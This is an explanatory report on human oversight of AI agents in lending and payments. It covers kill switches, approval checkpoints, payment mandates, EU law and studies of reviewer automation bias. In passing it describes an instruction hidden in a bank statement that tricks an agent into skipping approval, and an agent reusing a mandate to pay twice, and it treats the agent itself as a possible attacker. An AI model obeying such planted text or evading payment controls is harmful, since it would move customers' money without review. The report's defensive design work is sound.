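Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 began to apply to it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident.

The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

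In late July 2012, Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Between about 8:01 on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

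When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those orders were complete, but it didn't pass this to the router.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

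Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which started Power Peg on those too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, sold short another $3.15 billion, and eventually lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

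At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. A limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router almost at once, faster than any person watching a screen could have. Knight already had such technology in one trading group, where it automatically shut down some strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

A loan agent works more slowly than Knight's trading system. At 150 payments an hour and $12,000 each, the invented lender would pay out about $1.4 million in 45 minutes, so its staff have more time to react. But the loans might look ordinary, whereas Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong. Knight's attempted repair shows that, in both cases, staff should stop the trades or payments before looking for the cause.

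In light of the 97 emails, a lender could also have each alert hold the payment until a named person releases it, so that an unread alert delays a loan instead of letting it through. Since most alerts are false, a weak one should pause only the run that triggered it, while stronger evidence, such as a sudden fourfold rise in payments, should pause the whole agent.

### Stopping a loan agent

JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 comments on the FSB draft, suggests that firms keep the ability to halt, suspend, constrain or override an agent, or revoke its access. These measures differ in how much work they interrupt.

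| Measure | What continues | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or rate limit | All work below the limit | Always on |
| Hold on one run | Every other application | One suspicious application |
| Withdrawal of payment credentials | Reading documents and drafting offers | Payments look wrong, but the agent's other work seems sound |
| Manual work | Decisions by loan officers | The model is unavailable or unreliable |
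| Full shutdown | Nothing the agent does | A suspected attack, or access to forbidden systems |

Revoking an agent's credentials is more reliable than telling it to stop, because the payment system then refuses the agent's requests whether or not it obeys. An operator may hesitate to revoke credentials that the agent shares with payroll software, so this works better if the agent has its own.

Falling back to manual work requires enough staff. If the lender employs only the four or so officers it needs for large loans, shutting down the agent leaves about 1,800 applications a day waiting. The lender should decide in advance which applications to handle first and when to stop accepting new ones. JPMorganChase also recommends planning for failures outside the agent, such as an outage at the model provider, and checking that an agent doesn't keep retrying a failed step and make the problem worse.

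A full shutdown can interrupt a run at any point. RTS 6 requires trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind. The lender needs similar instructions for loans that a shutdown leaves unfinished.

| Where the run stopped | What the lender should do |
|---|---|
| The agent was still reading documents | Start the application again |
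| An officer had approved the loan, but the agent hadn't paid | Check that the approval matches the terms, then pay by hand |
| The agent had sent the payment instruction but had no reply | Ask the bank whether it made the transfer before doing anything else |
| The bank had paid, but the loan wasn't in the lender's accounts | Enter the loan by hand |
| The bank had paid the wrong amount or the wrong account | Ask the bank to recover the money, and contact the recipient |

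*TrajAD* (2026) proposes finding the first faulty step and returning the agent to its state just before that step. This avoids repeating the whole task, and it works for drafts and calculations. It doesn't reverse a completed transfer, because restoring the agent's earlier state leaves the money in the borrower's account. An agent restored to a point before the payment may also pay again.

A missing reply carries the same risk. The lender can prevent double payment by giving each loan a unique payment number and having the payment system reject any number it has already used. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their shutdown arrangements every year. A lender could run a similar test on a copy of its systems by stopping the agent while there are applications at every stage in the table, restarting it, and counting how many loans it paid twice or not at all.

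## Where human approval is required and how it is built in

At a human checkpoint, a person judges whether a particular loan is a good idea, and the agent can't pay it out until they approve it. Payment limits and kill switches also stop money from moving, but without evaluating the loan. A lender can't have a person review every action, so it has to choose where to put checkpoints and what to use elsewhere.

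The FSB draft lists several forms of human oversight. These four differ mainly in when people act.

| FSB's term | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Staff approve each health insurance claim |
| Human-on-the-loop | Check from time to time and step in when necessary | A chatbot alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated |
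| Human-in-command | Decide in advance how much the agent may do | A lender lets its agent pay up to $25,000 alone |
| Contestability | Hear appeals afterwards | A customer challenges a refused loan |

The invented lender uses several of these at once. Its managers set the $25,000 limit in advance, an officer approves the bakery's $48,000 loan, and operators respond to alerts about the smaller loans.

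### Which actions need approval

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Time to decide | Effect on the customer | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay out a $48,000 loan | Rarely | Hours or days | Five years of debt | Approval of each loan |
| Refuse a loan | Yes, by reconsidering | Days | Possibly the loss of a business | Approval of doubtful cases, and an appeal |
| Block a suspicious $60 card payment | Yes | Under a second | Usually a brief nuisance | Limits set in advance, and a quick appeal |
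| Close a low-risk money-laundering alert | Yes, by reopening it | Days | Usually none | Periodic checks |
| Send an order to an exchange | Only by trading again, perhaps at a loss | Milliseconds | Depends on whose money it is | Limits set in advance, and a kill switch |

An analyst can't approve card payments while shoppers wait at the till, so a bank has to set the agent's limits beforehand and correct mistakes later. Correcting mistakes later works for a blocked $60 payment, because the shopper can try again, but not for a loan that the borrower has already spent.

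Approval rules based only on payment amounts are the easiest to write, but they miss actions that move no money. For example, changing a supplier's bank details redirects every later payment to that supplier. The FSB draft suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. That would cover a loan agent's attempt to edit an account number.

### A checkpoint step by step

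The bakery's loan waited at the checkpoint for more than two hours, from the blocked instruction at 09:14 to the officer's approval at 11:32.

A rule in the payment system should trigger the checkpoint. If the agent alone decided when it needed approval, an instruction hidden in a bank statement could trick it into skipping the checkpoint. The agent can still ask for help. The FSB draft mentions systems that give a confidence score with each output, and a low score could also trigger the checkpoint.

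The payment system then saves the proposal, including the amount, account, interest rate and loan length, and computes its fingerprint. The agent can work on other applications in the meantime, but it can't edit this one.

The officer should see the terms exactly as the payment system holds them, rather than the agent's description of them. The screen should also show why the loan needs approval, the original documents and any figures that conflict. If transfers between the bakery's own accounts caused the doubled revenue, a line listing those transfers separately would have helped the officer more than a well-written summary.

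| The officer's choice | What the software does next |
|---|---|
| Approve | Releases exactly the payment in the proposal |
| Change, for example to $40,000 | Creates a new proposal, which the bakery must accept and the officer must approve |
| Refuse | Cancels the proposal and stops the agent from submitting a slightly different one |
| Escalate | Sends the file to someone with more authority and keeps the payment blocked |

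Without the option to escalate, an officer has to guess in doubtful cases. The system logs every decision the officer makes, with a copy of what the screen showed.

Before releasing the money, the payment system computes the fingerprint of the agent's instruction and compares it with the one the officer approved. It also checks that the approver is a loan officer, that the approval hasn't expired and that the agent hasn't already used it. The comparison prevents the fault that Arslan found in Janus, where an agent could use an approval for a small amount to pay a much larger one. The comparison also has to cover the account number, because if the approval contained only the bakery's name and the amount, an attacker could change the account and take the money.

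### Expiry, silence and second approvers

An approval should expire because the facts behind it can change. A bakery that was sound on Monday may have lost its lease by Friday. Anyone who gains control of the agent could also use an unused approval to move the $48,000. The agent paid the bakery four seconds after the officer approved the loan, so a one-hour expiry would not have interfered with the payment.

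If nobody responds to an approval request, the loan should not be paid out. If the lender instead released any loan that had waited four hours, loans would go out without review on a day when half the officers were ill. A fraudster could get the same result by flooding the queue with applications. But the lender shouldn't refuse an applicant just because its officers were busy. The unanswered request should go to a manager, since a US lender has only 30 days to respond to a completed application.

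An unanswered approval request is harder to handle when doing nothing is also dangerous. If an agent needs approval to freeze an account that a thief is emptying, the thief can finish while the request waits. But an agent that can freeze accounts without approval may leave an honest family unable to buy food. One compromise is to let the agent freeze an account on its own, but lift the freeze after an hour unless an analyst confirms it.

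The FSB draft includes a second approver as one of its options for large transactions. A second approver protects against a dishonest colleague as well as a careless one, so the lender should also require two approvers for actions that make fraud easier, such as raising the agent's limits or changing the account on an approved loan. The two approvers need separate log-ins, neither should have prepared the proposal, and both must approve the same fingerprint.

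A second approver may catch fewer errors than expected, because the same files can mislead both approvers. Suppose 100 files contain errors and each officer would miss 30 of them. If the two officers' misses were unrelated, both would miss only 9 (30% of 30). But if 20 of the files would mislead any officer, each officer misses 10 of the other 80, and both miss about one of those, so about 21 files get past both officers instead of 9. Both officers could miss the bakery's doubled revenue if they saw the same figure on their screens. The second officer would be more useful working from the bank statements.

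### How the limit determines the workload

The officer who reviewed the bakery's file spent six minutes on it. At that pace, reviewing the 200 daily applications above $25,000 takes 20 hours, or two and a half officers working eight hours each, so the lender needs three. At the ten minutes per file assumed earlier, it would need a little over four. The table shows other limits, using invented loan sizes.

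| Approval required above | Applications a day | Hours of review | Officers | Would one see the bakery's file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2,000 | 200 | 25 | Yes |
| $10,000 | 1,250 | 125 | 16 | Yes |
| $15,000 | 750 | 75 | 10 | Yes |
| $25,000 | 200 | 20 | 3 | Yes |
| $50,000 | 50 | 5 | 1 | No |

The hours are upper limits, because officers don't see applications that the agent refuses.

Lowering the limit from $25,000 to $15,000 adds 550 files and 55 hours of review. If the agent misreads revenue in 1% of applications, five or six of those files contain an error. At $60 an hour, the extra reviews cost $3,300, or $600 per misread file. If officers catch half the errors, the lender spends $1,200 for each one caught. A default on a $20,000 loan would usually cost the lender more than that, so the lower limit might pay for itself. But catching an error often won't prevent a default, because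 many misread figures don't change the decision and many borrowers with weaker revenue still repay.

Staffing for an average day also leaves the lender short of officers on busy days. Three officers can review 240 files in eight hours. If 300 arrive on the Monday after a holiday, 60 have to wait until Tuesday, and the officers will feel pressure to hurry.

Raising the limit saves money but leaves the lender with fewer people who can take over if the agent fails. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final text lists workforce deskilling as a risk of AI.

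The lender could also choose better files for review without adding to the workload. Suppose it lets repeat borrowers have up to $50,000 without approval, which removes 60 files a day, and requires approval above $10,000 for firms less than a year old, which adds 60. Officers still review 200 files, but more of them are from borrowers the lender knows little about. This is closer to the risk-based triggers that the FSB now recommends, according to The Express Tribune. However, it would have exempted the bakery, which had repaid three earlier loans, so no officer could have noticed the doubled revenue. The lender should therefore also send officers a random sample of exempt loans.

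Any limit per payment can be avoided by splitting the payment. An applicant who wants $48,000 without review can ask for $24,000 twice. To prevent this, the lender needs a cumulative limit as well. The agent may pay an amount *a* alone only if

a ≤ m and S + a ≤ B

where m is the limit per payment, S is what the lender has already paid this borrower in, say, the past 90 days, and B is the cumulative limit. If m and B are both $25,000, the first $24,000 goes through, but the second needs approval because the total would reach $48,000. The payment system should count loans to connected firms together, since one owner may apply through two companies. It should also update S as soon as it accepts an instruction. If it waits until the transfer is complete, two requests sent at the same moment could both pass.

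### Approval that customers give in advance

Customers have a similar problem when their agents shop for them, because the customer may be asleep when the agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its sign-in standards.

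The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firm that supplies the payment credentials, the merchant's payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

Suppose the bakery's owner asks a shopping agent to order flour. If she is present for the purchase, the merchant signs the final basket. She reviews it and approves both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that a language model is not allowed to run because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Both mandates contain the fingerprint of that basket, so the merchant's check fails if anyone changes the price afterwards.

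If she will be away, she approves *open* mandates that contain her conditions, such as 20 sacks of bread flour from either of two mills for at most $500. Before she approves them, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks she wants. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase and presents both sets. The merchant and the payment firms then check the purchase against her conditions with ordinary software, not a language model.

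AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a sample mandate for a $199 pair of trainers lasts one hour. If a merchant can't tell whether an offer meets the customer's conditions, it can return an error, and the customer then has to approve the final basket herself.

The specification also forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the merchant or payment firm rejected the previous attempt. Otherwise, the agent could use one permission to buy the flour twice. But this rule works only if the agent obeys it, so payment firms would be wise to refuse reused mandates themselves.

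For regular purchases, AP2 lets the owner limit the amount per payment, the total budget, the frequency and the number of payments. If she allowed weekly payments of up to $500 for a year, her agent could spend $26,000. A budget of $5,000 would stop it after ten payments of the full amount. Somebody has to keep a running total to enforce the budget, but if the mandate allows cards from two providers, each provider may see only its own payments.

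The documentation is still inconsistent about the unit for the largest single payment allowed. The definition uses cents, but the example below it is 100.50. Software that read a limit of 10,000 cents as $10,000 would allow payments a hundred times too large.

Mastercard worked with Google on a related format called Verifiable Intent, which keeps a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Mastercard has said it will build the format into Agent Pay, its service for payments by agents. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, version 0.1, uses a chain of signed credentials as evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person gave it. Fintech News Singapore reports that firms share only the minimum data needed for a fraud check or a dispute.

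Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, mainly deals with identity. The agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, so the merchant can distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot. The signature alone doesn't prove what the customer agreed to buy.

### What a mandate proves in a dispute

To settle a dispute under AP2, an investigator recomputes the fingerprints, checks the signatures and matches each mandate to its receipt. If everything agrees, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the customer and each firm saw.

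| Complaint | What the mandates can show |
|---|---|
| "I never approved this." | Whether the signature is valid, and whose key made it |
| "It paid too much." | Her limit and the amount paid |
| "It bought the wrong flour." | The items she allowed and the item in the basket |
| "I thought the limit included delivery." | The terms she approved, but not how she understood them |
| "The flour never arrived." | Nothing about the delivery |

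The first complaint can be hard to settle because AP2 lets either the customer or the company that provides the agent sign a mandate with their own key. If the company signs, the signature proves that the company recorded an approval, but not that the customer gave one. If the company's software caused the error, the company would be vouching for its own software.

The mandates also don't determine who bears the loss. AP2's specification doesn't cover the dispute procedure or how long firms must keep the evidence. The owner's bank might hold only the payment mandate, which includes the amount and the merchant but only a fingerprint of the basket. Version 0.2 has no automatic way for the bank to get the checkout mandate, so the bank would have to ask the merchant or the agent's provider.

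### What EU law requires

A mandate governs what a customer's agent may do. EU law also regulates what a firm's own system may decide about a customer.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

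Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain remote biometric identification systems. Both articles will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and is stricter about individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

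In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only supplies scores. A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

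The SCHUFA ruling makes it risky for a lender to rely on a token approval. If officers nearly always follow the score, their signatures may not be enough to make the decision a human one. The Court didn't say how often officers must disagree. EU data protection authorities finalised more practical guidelines in 2018, under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The bakery's officer had the authority, but a review based only on the agent's summary would probably not qualify.

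The invented lender's bigger problem would be its refusals, which no officer sees. Suppose it operated in the EU and all its applicants were sole traders. An agent that approves 60% of applications would refuse about 800 people a day. The lender would need to rely on one of the exceptions and, if that exception was contract or consent, offer a real appeal. If 5% of those refused appealed and each appeal took half an hour, appeals would take 20 hours a day, as much time as reviewing every application above $25,000.

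## How well human reviewers catch errors

The loan officer spent six minutes on the bakery's file and approved the $48,000 unchanged, although the revenue figure was twice the true amount. The checkpoint held the payment until she decided, but she had to meet five conditions to catch the error.

| What the reviewer needs | What that meant for the bakery | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
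| Information | The bank statements as well as the agent's summary | Officers rarely open the documents |
| Skill | Recognising a transfer between a firm's own accounts | New officers miss errors that experienced ones catch |
| Time | Long enough to read twelve statements | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
| Authority | The power to refuse the loan | Managers reverse most refusals |
| A reason to disagree | Pay that doesn't depend on approving loans | Officers lose a bonus when a loan falls through |

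Firms often take these conditions for granted. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examines such assumptions, including that reviewers have the authority to decide, that they have suitable ways to override the system and that explanations improve their oversight. A review can fail if even one condition is missing. An officer who sees only the agent's summary can't find the doubled revenue, however much time and authority she has.

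### Approving without looking

The best recent data on careless approval come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked for the user's permission before acting by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

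Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so the two together would have caught 943.

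Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and published these results to justify switching it on by default. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than an officer lending real money. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

If three officers share the invented lender's 200 large applications, each decides about 67 a day, which is past the point where the testers had almost stopped noticing errors. But an officer spends six minutes on each file rather than glancing at it, so the 5% figure doesn't apply. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but only 3% of its single requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but people seem to engage more when they judge a whole piece of work, and a loan is closer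 to a plan than to a single request.

People also stop approving each step as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Anthropic study behind that report, found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So part of the change is users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in. The figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

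Reviewers who do check the work can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and physiological signals as well as their results. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. The bakery's revenue was also a silent defect, because $31,400 is believable for a bakery.

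### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine didn't flag (an error of omission). The bakery's officer arguably made both errors, by accepting the agent's proposal and by not looking for transfers that nobody had pointed out.

A controlled experiment shows how strongly a chatbot can influence investment choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, 2026) asked people online to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it came from a bank with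 an interest in the outcome. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people had less effect.

The chatbot was trying to persuade people, which a loan agent normally doesn't do. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested plain recommendations. It asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each person either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation. Participants could revise their choice, and 81% did. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. Neither recommendation was a mistake, so the experiment measures how much advice changes people's choices, not how often they catch errors.

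Professionals can behave quite differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a large experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they received money, saw it triple and decided how much to return. The researchers used the results to train models that graded each person as a worker or borrower. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, which the "fair" version left out.

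In total, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some saw the fair model's grades, some saw the generic model's, and the rest decided without a model's grades. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers repaid.

Without a model's help, the professionals favoured women and Germans. When they used the generic model, which strongly favoured men, their choices disadvantaged women. With the fair model, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. This result poses a problem for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises as vague about automation bias.

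The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model, though that advantage is probably inflated because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people.

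A reviewer may approve bad proposals, reject good ones, or do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Overriding AI advice isn't always harmful. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large European savings bank, bankers had the final say over AI investment advice, and the results went against the fear that they would override it inefficiently. A lender can't infer its own officers' error rate from any of these studies.

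Incentives affect what reviewers choose to find out. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans paid out has a reason not to open the bank statements. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's professionals similarly put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

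### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Neither case involved an AI agent, but in both, people approved an enormous error on a screen built to prevent such errors.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion.

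The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings across 40 screens, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. One warning should have compared the whole basket with a $100 million limit, but it didn't show the basket's value because of the missing data. The trader could override all the "soft" warnings with one click, without scrolling, and did so. "Hard" blocks, which a trader can't override, stopped $248 billion of the orders. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK.

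Citigroup's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares in the next 14 minutes, while several European share indices fell sharply. The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system, which showed a large and growing position in the wrong direction. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined it a total of about £62 million.

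Both regulators focused on the controls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticises a pop-up that traders could easily "click through" and the lack of a hard limit on the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but London did not get one, of $4 billion, until eleven days after the incident.

The second mistake involved a larger sum but did less damage. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report. A sanctions filter had held up four small payments to an account in Brazil. Staff cleared the payments, but they remained stuck, so an employee had to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount box already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete.

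When Citigroup mistakenly credited $81 trillion to a customer's account, one employee missed the error and a second, who checked the entry, missed it too. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted, and Citigroup reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup told CBS News that a payment of that size could not have gone out (*Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*). An internal report listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year and 13 the year before.

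In each case, people looking at the entry missed the error, and someone later found it by comparing the entry with a separate record. The second check on the $81 trillion entry added little, presumably because the checker looked at much the same information as the first employee. Having two officers review the bakery's loan carries the same risk.

In the share basket case, one missing data feed disabled two checks at once, and the software carried on without them. A lender's software should refuse to accept an approval when a check can't run. It should also show the most serious conflict in one line at the top of the approval screen, such as "the agent's revenue figure is twice the deposits from customers". If an amount could never be right, the software should block it and not let the reviewer override the block, because a person who has just dismissed 711 warnings may well dismiss another.

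### Measuring a checkpoint

A lender can measure how often officers override the agent, how long their reviews take and how many planted errors they catch. The audit log already contains the data for the first two measures, but they are easy to misread.

The override rate alone doesn't show how well officers catch an agent's errors. If the agent is wrong in 1% of files, officers who catch every error and change nothing else will override it 1% of the time, but so will officers who pick one file in a hundred at random. The lender has to examine the overrides to tell them apart. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of a small-business lender where officers have the final say, treats the gap between their decisions and the AI's recommendations as their contribution. Whether that contribution helps depends on how the loans turn out, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would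 have repaid.

Review times can show that a review was too short, but not that it was good. In six minutes, the officer could give each of the bakery's twelve statements an average of 30 seconds at most. If reviewers typically spent 20 seconds per file, that would show they weren't reading the files. A long review might mean careful work, an interruption or, as in *Looks Fine to Me*, checks that couldn't have found the fault.

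A tester can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. The tester copies old applications, puts one error in each and adds them to the officers' ordinary queue. The payment system must block payment on these test files, even if an officer approves them. Officers should know that tests take place but not which files are tests. The tester also needs to include some copies without errors, because otherwise an officer who refused every application would get a perfect score.

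Say the lender plants 40 errors over a month of 20 working days, two a day, and the officers catch 30. The estimated catch rate is 75%. With so few files, chance could have moved the result a good deal. A standard 95% range, the Wilson interval, is

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the share caught (0.75), n is the number of planted errors (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% range. This gives about 60% to 86%. If the officers had caught 300 of 400, the range would be 71% to 79%.

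If the agent misreads revenue in 1% of the 200 large applications a day, about 40 real errors reach the officers each month. Across the range, they would miss about 6 to 16 of them. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The average can also hide large differences, as these invented results show.

| Planted error | Files | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The payment account isn't the applicant's | 10 | 10 |
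| The loan is longer than the policy allows | 10 | 9 |
| The agent's summary leaves out a debt | 10 | 7 |
| Internal transfers count as revenue | 10 | 4 |

A manager who saw only the 75% catch rate would not know that officers miss most errors like the bakery's. They caught four out of ten, but this is a rough estimate and the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so the lender should plant more errors of that type before it redesigns anything. It also shouldn't rank individual officers on these results, since each of three officers would have seen only about 13 planted errors.

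Planting two test errors a day doubles the number officers see, which may make them more alert than usual. The results would then overstate how well officers normally catch errors, but the added alertness may also improve reviews if the tests continue. The tests take little time. Officers spend four hours on the 40 extra files, at six minutes each, and the tester's time is additional.

### Which remedies help

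There is fairly good evidence that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they make their own decision before seeing it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found this effect. A full review in advance would slow every file, but the officer could read the statements and enter just the monthly revenue before seeing the agent's figure of $31,400. If this took an extra three minutes per file, it would add ten hours a day across all 200 files, or one hour if the lender did it for a random 20.

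The software should compare the two numbers and hold the loan if they are far apart, rather than rely on the officer to defend hers. Most of the South Korean savers moved towards the recommendation even though they had chosen their own portfolios before seeing it.

Loan officers also made more accurate decisions when prompted to challenge the AI, according to a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). They rejected fewer good applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals, and the improvement came from cases where the officer and the AI disagreed. The invented lender would currently get little of this benefit because its officers never see the applications that the agent rejects.

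Reviewers would probably catch more errors if they had fewer items to check, given how quickly the Claude Code testers' attention faded. Software can handle the routine checks and leave the unusual cases to people, which is roughly what Anthropic did. Its classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so a lender that copied this approach would have to test the software with planted errors too.

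The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. If attention fades after 50 decisions, a fresh person should do better, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether changing reviewers restores the catch rate. Rotation can also hand the queue to someone who doesn't know it, as happened with Citigroup's share basket. The team that normally watched the trading desk's orders was on leave that morning, and the covering team, which usually monitored clients' orders, failed to act on 284 alerts. Short breaks and a mix of tasks may be safer than rotation.

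*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. When they were given a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it barely changed their accuracy. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. A list of the deposits that make up the $31,400 would make checking that much easier for the officer, unlike a paragraph about healthy cash flow.

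### Whether approval counts as a safeguard

Some critics think requiring human approval can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people can't do what most of these policies ask, and that requiring oversight therefore legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision, and that person takes the blame for the system's faults. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

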